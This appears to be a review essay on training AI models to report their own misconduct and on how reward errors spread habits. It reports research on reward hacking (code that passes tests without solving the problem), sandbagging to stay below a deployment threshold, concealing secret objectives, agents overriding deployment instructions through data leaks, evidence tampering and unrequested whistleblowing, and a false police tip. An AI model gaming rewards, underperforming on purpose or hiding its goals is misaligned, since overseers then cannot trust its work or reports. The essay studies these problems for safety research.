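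The comparison with a trained policy works best for this shift in threshold. A policy trained on rare positives can also drift towards never acting while its internal activations still distinguish the cases. But people recover after brief practice, whereas a policy that has stopped acting may produce no samples from which to recover. The comparison is weaker still for a deployed filter, because its parameters are fixed and a long run of harmless requests doesn't make it less likely to flag the next harmful one. Anthropic also deliberately set a low threshold for Fable 5's filters, so they raised too many alarms, whereas human screeners raise too few.

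People who have to respond to too many alarms can later miss real ones. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and 88.8% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false.

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work and found that 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly after a run of such alarms. The study was observational, so heavier workloads could explain some of the delay.

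Fable 5's filters block requests automatically, so this kind of fatigue can't make them miss more. It could affect any staff who review flagged conversations, and a developer who relies on those reviews has to consider how much of the reviewers' limited attention each false alarm takes up.

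## Models trained to report their own misconduct

A developer who can't check every output could ask the model to report when it has broken an instruction. Such reports are useful only if they are selective. Models can easily learn to always report or never report, just as they can with refusals, and either habit leaves reviewers unable to tell from the reports which outputs broke an instruction.

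If reporting a violation lowers the reward for the answer that contains it, training teaches the model to hide violations as well as avoid them.

### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession when a system message asks for one after the main answer. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer.

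Suppose a model cheats on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and earns one point. If a single reward covered both the code and the confession, the model could lose that point by admitting it cheated. With separate rewards, it keeps the point whatever it confesses, and an honest confession earns more than a dishonest one.

Separating the rewards also prevents the opposite problem, in which a model could gain by breaking rules in obvious ways that are easy to confess. Confidence reports scored on calibration alone had a similar flaw, because a deliberately wrong answer earned full marks.

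Confession training uses separate rewards, but it still changes the same parameters that produce ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this could in theory make those answers worse. Its method puts the honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is inactive while the model writes its main answer.

### Why honesty might earn more than lying

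The reward model that grades confessions can make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack, so hacking earns more. A false denial in the confession might also fool the reward model half the time. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, and if the reward model accepts that account more than half the time, confessing earns more than denying.

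The argument therefore depends on the reward model accepting true admissions more often than false denials. This is plausible for a blatant hack, because checking an admission only requires checking one specific claim, while checking a denial requires searching the whole answer for faults. If a violation is so subtle that the reward model would almost never find it, a denial could earn as much reward as an admission, which would remove the incentive to confess.

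OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak model to judge both the main answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, which the judge was bad at checking. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whether or not the count was right. As training went on, the judge became less accurate at detecting these failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed. According to Barak and colleagues, accuracy also stayed high when the model had followed the instructions, so it had not just learned to confess every time.

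This is a favourable test because miscounted words are easy to point out, but it shows that a judge too weak to train good answers can still be good enough to train honest confessions.

### What the 4.4% figure measures

Each answer and confession together have four possible outcomes:

| | Model confesses | Model does not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Model broke an instruction | True positive | False negative |
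| Model complied | False positive | True negative |

Across evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports an average false-negative probability of 4.4%. This is the share of all cases in which the model broke an instruction and did not confess. It is not the share of violations that went unreported, which depends on how often the model broke instructions:

| Share of cases with a violation | Share of violations unreported |
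|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 4.4% | 100% |

A model that misbehaved in 4.4% of cases and never confessed would have the same headline figure as one that misbehaved in half of all cases and confessed most of the time when it did.

The 4.4% also leaves out false confessions, which matter more when violations are rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, in which an agent makes its work look more successful than it was, in 1.8% of real coding sessions. Suppose a model confesses to 90% of such cases. In 100,000 sessions, it would correctly confess 1,620 times. The number of false confessions depends on how often it confesses in the other 98,200:

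| False-confession rate | False confessions | Share of confessions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 | 94% |
| 1% | 982 | 62% |
| 5% | 4,910 | 25% |

How many false confessions are acceptable depends on the cost ratio, as with any other flag.

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. They gave another model a definition of the bad behaviour in each evaluation and had it classify the confessions. When the bad behaviour had not occurred, the model usually denied it or didn't mention it, about as often before training as after. When it had occurred, the model was much more likely after training to admit that it had failed an objective, whereas before, it had often said it was unsure. Training therefore seems to have reduced missed confessions without causing many more false ones.

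Results appeared to get worse on one evaluation, which tested sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline.

According to OpenAI, most of the other missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. More honesty wouldn't fix these cases, since a model can't confess to an error it hasn't detected.

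Training a model to confess requires no labels showing whether it complied, so a developer could do it in every reinforcement learning environment instead of only in special safety tests. Most examples would presumably contain no serious misconduct, but because a confession covers every instruction, small failures such as a wrong word count may give the model practice in admitting faults. OpenAI has tested the method only at a limited scale.

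Confessions also don't stop the misbehaviour, and their fixed format may miss problems the developer didn't think to ask about. Barak and colleagues see them as a complement to monitoring a model's written reasoning. In their tests, another model was often worse at detecting the influence of a hint or bias from confessions than from the reasoning, although confessions helped in some cases.

### Creating mistakes to confess

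Another method, self-report fine-tuning, uses supervised training on simple factual questions. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two conversations. The model answers correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the resulting 770 conversations, including the wrong answers.

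GPT-4.1 could answer nearly all such questions, so it made few mistakes to confess. Self-report fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to make new mistakes instead of resampling those few. Because half of the answers are wrong, a model that always confesses or always denies is right only half of the time.

Li and colleagues then tested the model on four long tasks in which the system prompt gave it a secret objective to conceal. In one, it acted as a tutor while trying to obtain the user's email address. In another, it booked flights for a group while favouring an expensive airline. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had hidden goals. Before fine-tuning, the model always denied having any, for an F1 score of 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98. In control runs without a secret objective, it falsely admitted to one 0% to 1% of the time. That rate is a rough estimate because it comes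 from 80 control conversations, each questioned ten times.

The fine-tuned model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. When the prompt supplied an innocent cover story, the share of details revealed fell from 55% to 7% on the email task but showed no clear change on the other three. The training did not significantly change how often the model carried out its secret objective.

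The wrong answers had side effects. Li and colleagues also trained versions of the model on only one half of each conversation, either the answer or the reply about whether it was true. These are the percentages on held-out tests:

| Trained on | Factual answers right | Honest when asked | Followed system instruction over conflicting user request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original GPT-4.1) | 99 | 98 | 72 |
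| Answers and admissions | 61 | 96 | 61 |
| Answers only | 66 | 73 | 29 |
| Admissions only | 95 | 96 | 78 |

The original model was already honest about simple factual errors when nothing encouraged it to lie, so the training mainly improved its honesty under pressure. That improvement depended on training on the wrong answers as well as the admissions. The version trained only on admissions kept nearly all its accuracy, but it was much worse at admitting secret objectives on two tasks and revealed no details of them on any task.

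The weaker obedience to system instructions could have made the model reveal more without making it more honest, because the order to keep the objective secret was a system instruction. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the effect but doubt that it explains all of it.

The accuracy of the admissions also mattered. When the researchers reversed 10% of them, so that the model sometimes denied a real error or admitted an error when its answer was correct, honesty transferred less well to the new tasks. In another experiment with very hard questions, admissions had to match what the model seemed to believe. Training it to reject its confident but mistaken answers largely removed the benefit.

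The damage to accuracy was fairly limited in scope. Li and colleagues found no significant drop on three difficult benchmarks, although the model had to be prompted to reason step by step because its training had taught it to answer briefly.

A developer could avoid the side effects by leaving the deployed model unchanged and using the fine-tuned copy only as an auditor. When asked about the original GPT-4.1's conversations, the copy detected secret objectives with an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.98 for its own. It also revealed less detail, and cover stories misled it more often.

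### Training on the model's own mistakes

Teaching a model to answer wrongly seems unnecessary if it already makes mistakes, so in a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried using its existing mistakes instead. They asked GPT-4.1 a set of multiple-choice questions ten times each and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. One version of the training data used wrong answers the model had given, and another used wrong options it had never chosen, with the same questions and wording.

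They then took SimpleQA questions that the original model had answered correctly and used them to test versions trained on free-form answers. The version trained on answers it would never have given got 48% wrong. This is close to the share of wrong answers in its training data, which suggests that it had learned how often to be wrong and applied that rate to new questions. The version trained on its own mistakes got 11% wrong, compared with 9% for the original model on this test. A model trained with Li and colleagues' original recipe got 43% wrong.

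Training on the model's own mistakes fixed most of the damage to accuracy, but honesty transferred much less well. In one test, the researchers gave each model a right or wrong answer and told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake. The version trained on unfamiliar errors scored 0.48 on Youden's J, while the version trained on its own mistakes scored 0.05, about the same as the untrained model. When the prompt only told the models to defend their answers, both trained versions still confessed and the untrained one did not.

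The gap was larger on the tutoring tasks with secret objectives. Only the version trained on unfamiliar errors reliably revealed its objective when asked open-ended questions.

Chaurasia and colleagues could not explain the difference, and the results counted against two possible explanations. Models trained on weakly held mistakes did no better than models trained on strongly held ones. This is evidence against the idea that the model believed its own mistakes, so the training didn't teach it to admit anything it knew to be false. Both trained versions also rejected unfamiliar wrong answers 89% of the time, which suggests they had not learned only to reject their own answers.

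All these results come from GPT-4.1, and most from a single random seed, so another training run might give a different gap. Chaurasia and colleagues consider the follow-up a negative result and regard the original recipe as suitable for auditing but not for training a model that people will use.

### When any report earns credit

The confession reward discourages false admissions because it scores accuracy, but an incentive that rewards reporting itself does not discourage them. In *Do AI models want to be watched?*, Golchin (2026) gave several reasoning models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to a monitor. The tasks tempted them to follow a planted hint, use an apparently leaked answer, or tailor advice to a user's demographic group. GPT-5 judged whether each session warranted a report.

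All the incentives were instructions in the prompt, and Golchin did not train the models. Every prompt told the model to report any misbehaviour, but the pressure to use the tools varied:

| Instruction about the tools | Reports as a share of warranted cases |
|---|---|
| Use is optional | About 16% |
| Must use at least one | About 87% |
| Evaluation depends partly on using at least one | About 147% |

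A figure of 147% means at least 47 of every 147 reports, or nearly a third, were unwarranted or repeated. The true share could be higher, because unnecessary reports can offset missed cases in this ratio, as they can in the 87% figure. When the prompt required tool use, gpt-oss-120b sent reports in about 72% of cases although only about 57% warranted one, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reporting rate in one setup rose only from zero to about 22%.

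The extra reports all concerned minor misbehaviour, which Golchin defined as appearing in the model's reasoning or actions without affecting its output. The models reported almost no medium-severity cases and no high-severity ones, where the misbehaviour had materially shaped the output. The increase in reports therefore did not improve coverage of the most serious cases.

The wording of the incentive may explain much of the over-reporting. The incentive gave credit for using a tool, whether or not the report was accurate or important, so a false alarm carried no penalty and a trivial report earned as much as a serious one. The best response under the cost-ratio threshold is to report every time. A training reward with the same structure would probably encourage the same behaviour, but the experiment can't show how strong the effect would be.

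### Unrequested reports to outsiders

Models may also report other people's suspected misconduct to outside parties, such as regulators, without the user's instruction or knowledge. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, studied this behaviour by placing agents in staged but realistic situations that contained evidence of misconduct.

The rate varied widely between model families and depended on the set-up. A system prompt that encouraged the agent to act morally raised it substantially. More complex tasks lowered it, as did giving the agent more tools and a detailed workflow. A developer therefore can't assume that a rate measured in one product will apply to another that uses the same model.

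The same results suggest ways to reduce unwanted reports without a training penalty, such as removing a broad moral instruction or giving the agent a clearer workflow. A penalty on reporting wrongdoing could also suppress reports the developer wants, including confessions.

*Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* (ICML 2026) tested agents that process confidential documents in regulated industries. Across 128 scenarios, open models overrode their deployment instructions up to 47.7% of the time. That figure includes data leaks and evidence tampering as well as whistleblowing, so it is not the rate of reports to outsiders.

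An agent often sees only part of the evidence. *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes a warning from Anthropic that whistleblowing by its Opus models could misfire if users give them incomplete or misleading information and prompt them to act boldly on it. Misconduct is presumably rare in most workplaces, so even a fairly accurate agent could accuse more innocent people than guilty ones.

False reports can also come from agents that have no evidence. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide in July 2026. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip reached a real investigation, but it was not whistleblowing, because the model was not reporting misconduct it had come across.

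## A verbal habit that spread beyond the setting that rewarded it

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and the habit grew over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of the habit to a reward that applied only in an optional ChatGPT personality called "Nerdy". Goblin metaphors do little harm, but because the word is rare and easy to count, this is an unusually clear case of a habit spreading across contexts.

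### From one personality to the rest of ChatGPT

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

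The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where the mentions came from. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was therefore about 27 times the average (66.7/2.5), while the rate for all other responses was about a third of the average (33.3/97.5), a 78-fold difference.

Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the gap. To look for other causes, researchers compared outputs produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. This percentage doesn't show how large the bonus was, and OpenAI says only that the rewards for creature metaphors were "particularly high".

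The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that mentions of the words without the prompt rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. If training had changed only the response to the Nerdy prompt, the rate elsewhere would have stayed flat. A bias shared between contexts, as in the two-context model, would produce this pattern. Suppose the log-odds of a creature word are the sum of a term for the prompt and a bias that applies everywhere. While the word is rare, raising the bias by 1 multiplies the word's probability by about 2.7 under any prompt.

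Reusing the model's outputs probably made the tic more common in later models, because some rewarded outputs contained it and those models learned from such outputs through supervised fine-tuning. Supervised training can reinforce a habit without a reward and, unlike a policy gradient, pushes strongly even on rare words. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised data for GPT-5.5.

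### Why some habits stay where they were trained

OpenAI doesn't describe training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward, so its account can't rule out other causes. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments inspired by the case. They fine-tuned small open models, each with one fixed system prompt, on answers that all contained the word "goblin", then tested them under other prompts.

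The habit did not always spread. Four trained behaviours, including goblin mentions and flattery, spread less when the model's internal activations under the training prompt were further from those under its default prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a default persona influences the model in every context, so training that changes this persona affects the model's behaviour in all of them.

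The order of training mattered too. These are the percentages of answers that mentioned goblins after training under the default prompt, under a different prompt, or under both in turn:

| Goblin training | Under the different prompt | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Different prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Default prompt, then different prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Training under the different prompt alone led to almost no goblins elsewhere, but when it followed the default-prompt training, it raised the rate elsewhere from 46.4% to 68.0%. OpenAI's reuse of outputs may have had a similar effect by putting goblins into ordinary training data, so that the habit spread more easily when later Nerdy training rewarded it. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared, because every training answer in this experiment contained a goblin and OpenAI doesn't say what share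 of its own training data did.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy, a KL anchor that applies only under the default prompt and lets the model change in the training context. When they trained Llama on goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the anchor cut goblin mentions elsewhere from 50.5% to 6.1%. Mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.0%.

In reinforcement learning on coding problems where a model could cheat by writing its own test function, the anchor reduced cheating from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2%, even under the training prompt, where it did not apply. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model no longer sampled the cheat often enough to learn it. The reduction was welcome here, but the same anchor might also block a rare behaviour that a developer wants in the training context.

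### Four remedies

OpenAI took four measures, which differ in how precisely they aim at the habit:

| Remedy | Target | What it could over-suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Retire Nerdy | One context | The playful style its users chose |
| Remove the reward that favoured creatures | The incentive | Little, unless the wanted style depended on it |
| Filter creature words out of training data | The words, however used | Ordinary discussion of animals and folklore |
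| Tell Codex to avoid creatures | The words, in one product, with an exception | Apt comparisons and examples |

Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 was a quick but blunt fix. If its users' later responses mentioned goblins at the same rate as everyone else's, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. The other third of mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI did see a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5, which launched without Nerdy, mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

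Removing the reward is the most precise of the four, since it ends the incentive without penalising anything. But it doesn't undo what a model has already learned, and a new model can still learn the habit from older models' examples.

A word filter addresses that second problem, but its precision depends on how people and models use each word. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the share of responses that contain a phrase from the share in which the phrase is unwarranted. Dividing the second share by the first gives the proportion of a filter's removals that are correct. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tic words but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter on "frog" would remove mostly good examples. OpenAI doesn't say whether its filter accounted for context.

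The instruction to Codex, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes in full, names the six tic words, adds "other animals or creatures", and makes an exception for anything "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The added phrase also covers frogs, and the high bar for relevance could exclude a useful comparison. But an instruction is easy to reverse, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove this one. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports that the wording was already public in a document OpenAI had posted on GitHub.

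OpenAI's account has no figures for models trained after the fix, so it can't show whether removing the reward and filtering the data worked. Wu and colleagues reviewed evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models from any developer.

### When a scoring error takes over

The Nerdy reward consistently favoured a feature that nobody had meant to reward, which is a systematic error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, investigated when such errors take over training. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and deliberately introduced faults into the program that checked the answers.

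Random faults in the checker did limited damage, but systematic faults could do far more. OLMo3-7B, an open model, got 16.2% of test answers right before training. After training, it got 93.5% right with an accurate checker and 87.4% with one that accepted half of all wrong answers at random. Accuracy was only 54.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and 2.0% when the word was "python".

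To earn the "Certainly" reward, the model opened with the word and then did the arithmetic as before. Its accuracy stopped improving because nearly every answer now earned full reward, which left little difference in reward between answers to learn from. To earn the "python" reward, the model instead wrote some code and made up the output.

To measure how well a pattern fits the task, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. They score the model's outputs with an accurate checker, calculate each output's group-relative advantage, and average this over the outputs that contain the pattern. A positive value means that these outputs tend to be better than the rest. They then trained separate copies of OLMo with checkers that each accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Here are four of the results:

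| Rewarded phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases fit the task about equally badly, but only the more common one ruined the model, which ended up repeating its prompt. The rarer one disappeared because the model earned reward more reliably by avoiding it and answering correctly. Phrases that fitted the task became more common even when they started out rare, and they kept accuracy below what an accurate checker would have produced.

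The checker's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether training will succeed. The "reason step by" checker accepted every right answer and, at the start, only about 13% of wrong ones, giving it a Youden's J of roughly 0.87. Earlier theory predicts that training can succeed whenever J is above zero, if the errors are random.

By this account, mentioning goblins was the kind of habit that can grow even when it starts out rare. An answer with a goblin metaphor can be just as correct and helpful as one without, so nothing else in the reward would have discouraged the word. This would also explain why OpenAI saw no failing evaluation or odd training metric that pointed to the problem. But the company reported neither a conditional advantage nor the size of the bonus for creature words, so the comparison with checkers that gave full marks for a phrase alone is loose.

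Grading answers more accurately may not remove such a habit. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker for one step in ten, accuracy largely recovered in the milder cases, but the model usually kept the rewarded pattern and combined it with correct reasoning. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use an accurate checker at every second step.

Errors in the other direction, where the checker rejected correct answers, mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical format, the model stopped using the format and reached nearly its usual accuracy (93.0%). When a more extreme checker rejected every answer in English, a small Qwen model learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese. A penalty on a surface feature can therefore remove the feature completely while the model still learns the task, which is a problem if the feature is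 sometimes wanted.

### Penalties written during training

The faults in these experiments were known in advance. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, propose a method called Dynalize for finding unknown ones while the model trains. The main reward comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, and the full reward for a response is

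reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of active penalties it triggers)

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for flaws in responses that scored above their group's average, since training reinforces those. It can add one penalty at a time, described in words, but only for a flaw it finds in responses to at least two prompts. A second pass rejects duplicates. A smaller model then checks every new response against the list, and a penalty lapses when no response in a step triggers it. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that the penalty's size still affects training.

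Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, clinical counselling and short stories. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. Replies also asked several questions at once, lectured patients on psychology and restated what they had just said. By the end of training, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

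Some habits spread to text that the reward model never scored. The story prompts came from a Reddit forum, and the share of the model's reasoning that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%.

External benchmarks show the effect on quality. "Late" is the average for steps 150 to 200.

| | Counselling (1–6): peak | Late | Stories (0–100): peak | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
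| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The reward model gave higher scores to the version trained without penalties, even as that version's benchmark results fell. About half of the late improvement in counselling came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which covers natural, unrepetitive language. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured the method. However, two other judges rescored the counselling conversations and found gaps at least as large.

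The penalties reduced the habits. At the end of training, counselling replies averaged fewer than two of the listed habits with penalties, compared with more than four without penalties. The most common habits persisted at low rates, while several rarer ones disappeared within a few steps.

The method could still over-suppress. Baldo and colleagues point out that opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless and becomes a problem only when most replies do it. But the penalty applies to every reply that opens this way, so the surest way for a model to avoid it is never to use the opening. One of the story penalties covers embedded documents and system logs, which some good stories use. The benchmark gains suggest that such losses were small overall, though the researchers did not test whether legitimate uses survived.

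Overlapping penalties could add to the problem. Five of the 20 counselling penalties, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern unrequested explanations of psychology or technique. The model may have begun producing versions that the earlier wording didn't cover, or the duplicate check may have been too lenient. A reply that triggered all five would lose 2.5 points, compared with an average reward-model score of about 1 late in training.

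Small samples also delay detection. If a habit appears independently in 10% of responses, there is about an 84% chance that it will show up under at least two prompts in any one check. At 1%, the chance is about 4%. A tic as rare as the goblins would probably go unnoticed until training had made it much more common.

New habits did replace old ones when Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model instead. They added about 15,000 pairs in which a reply without the listed habits beat one with them, and trained a new counselling model. Quality again rose and then fell when they used the new reward model alone. In a run with evolving penalties, the list of habits was mostly different, although stacked questions and long restatements returned. One new habit was ending a conversation with a curt fragment such as "Night.", nearly the opposite of the padding that many of the original penalties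 had targeted.
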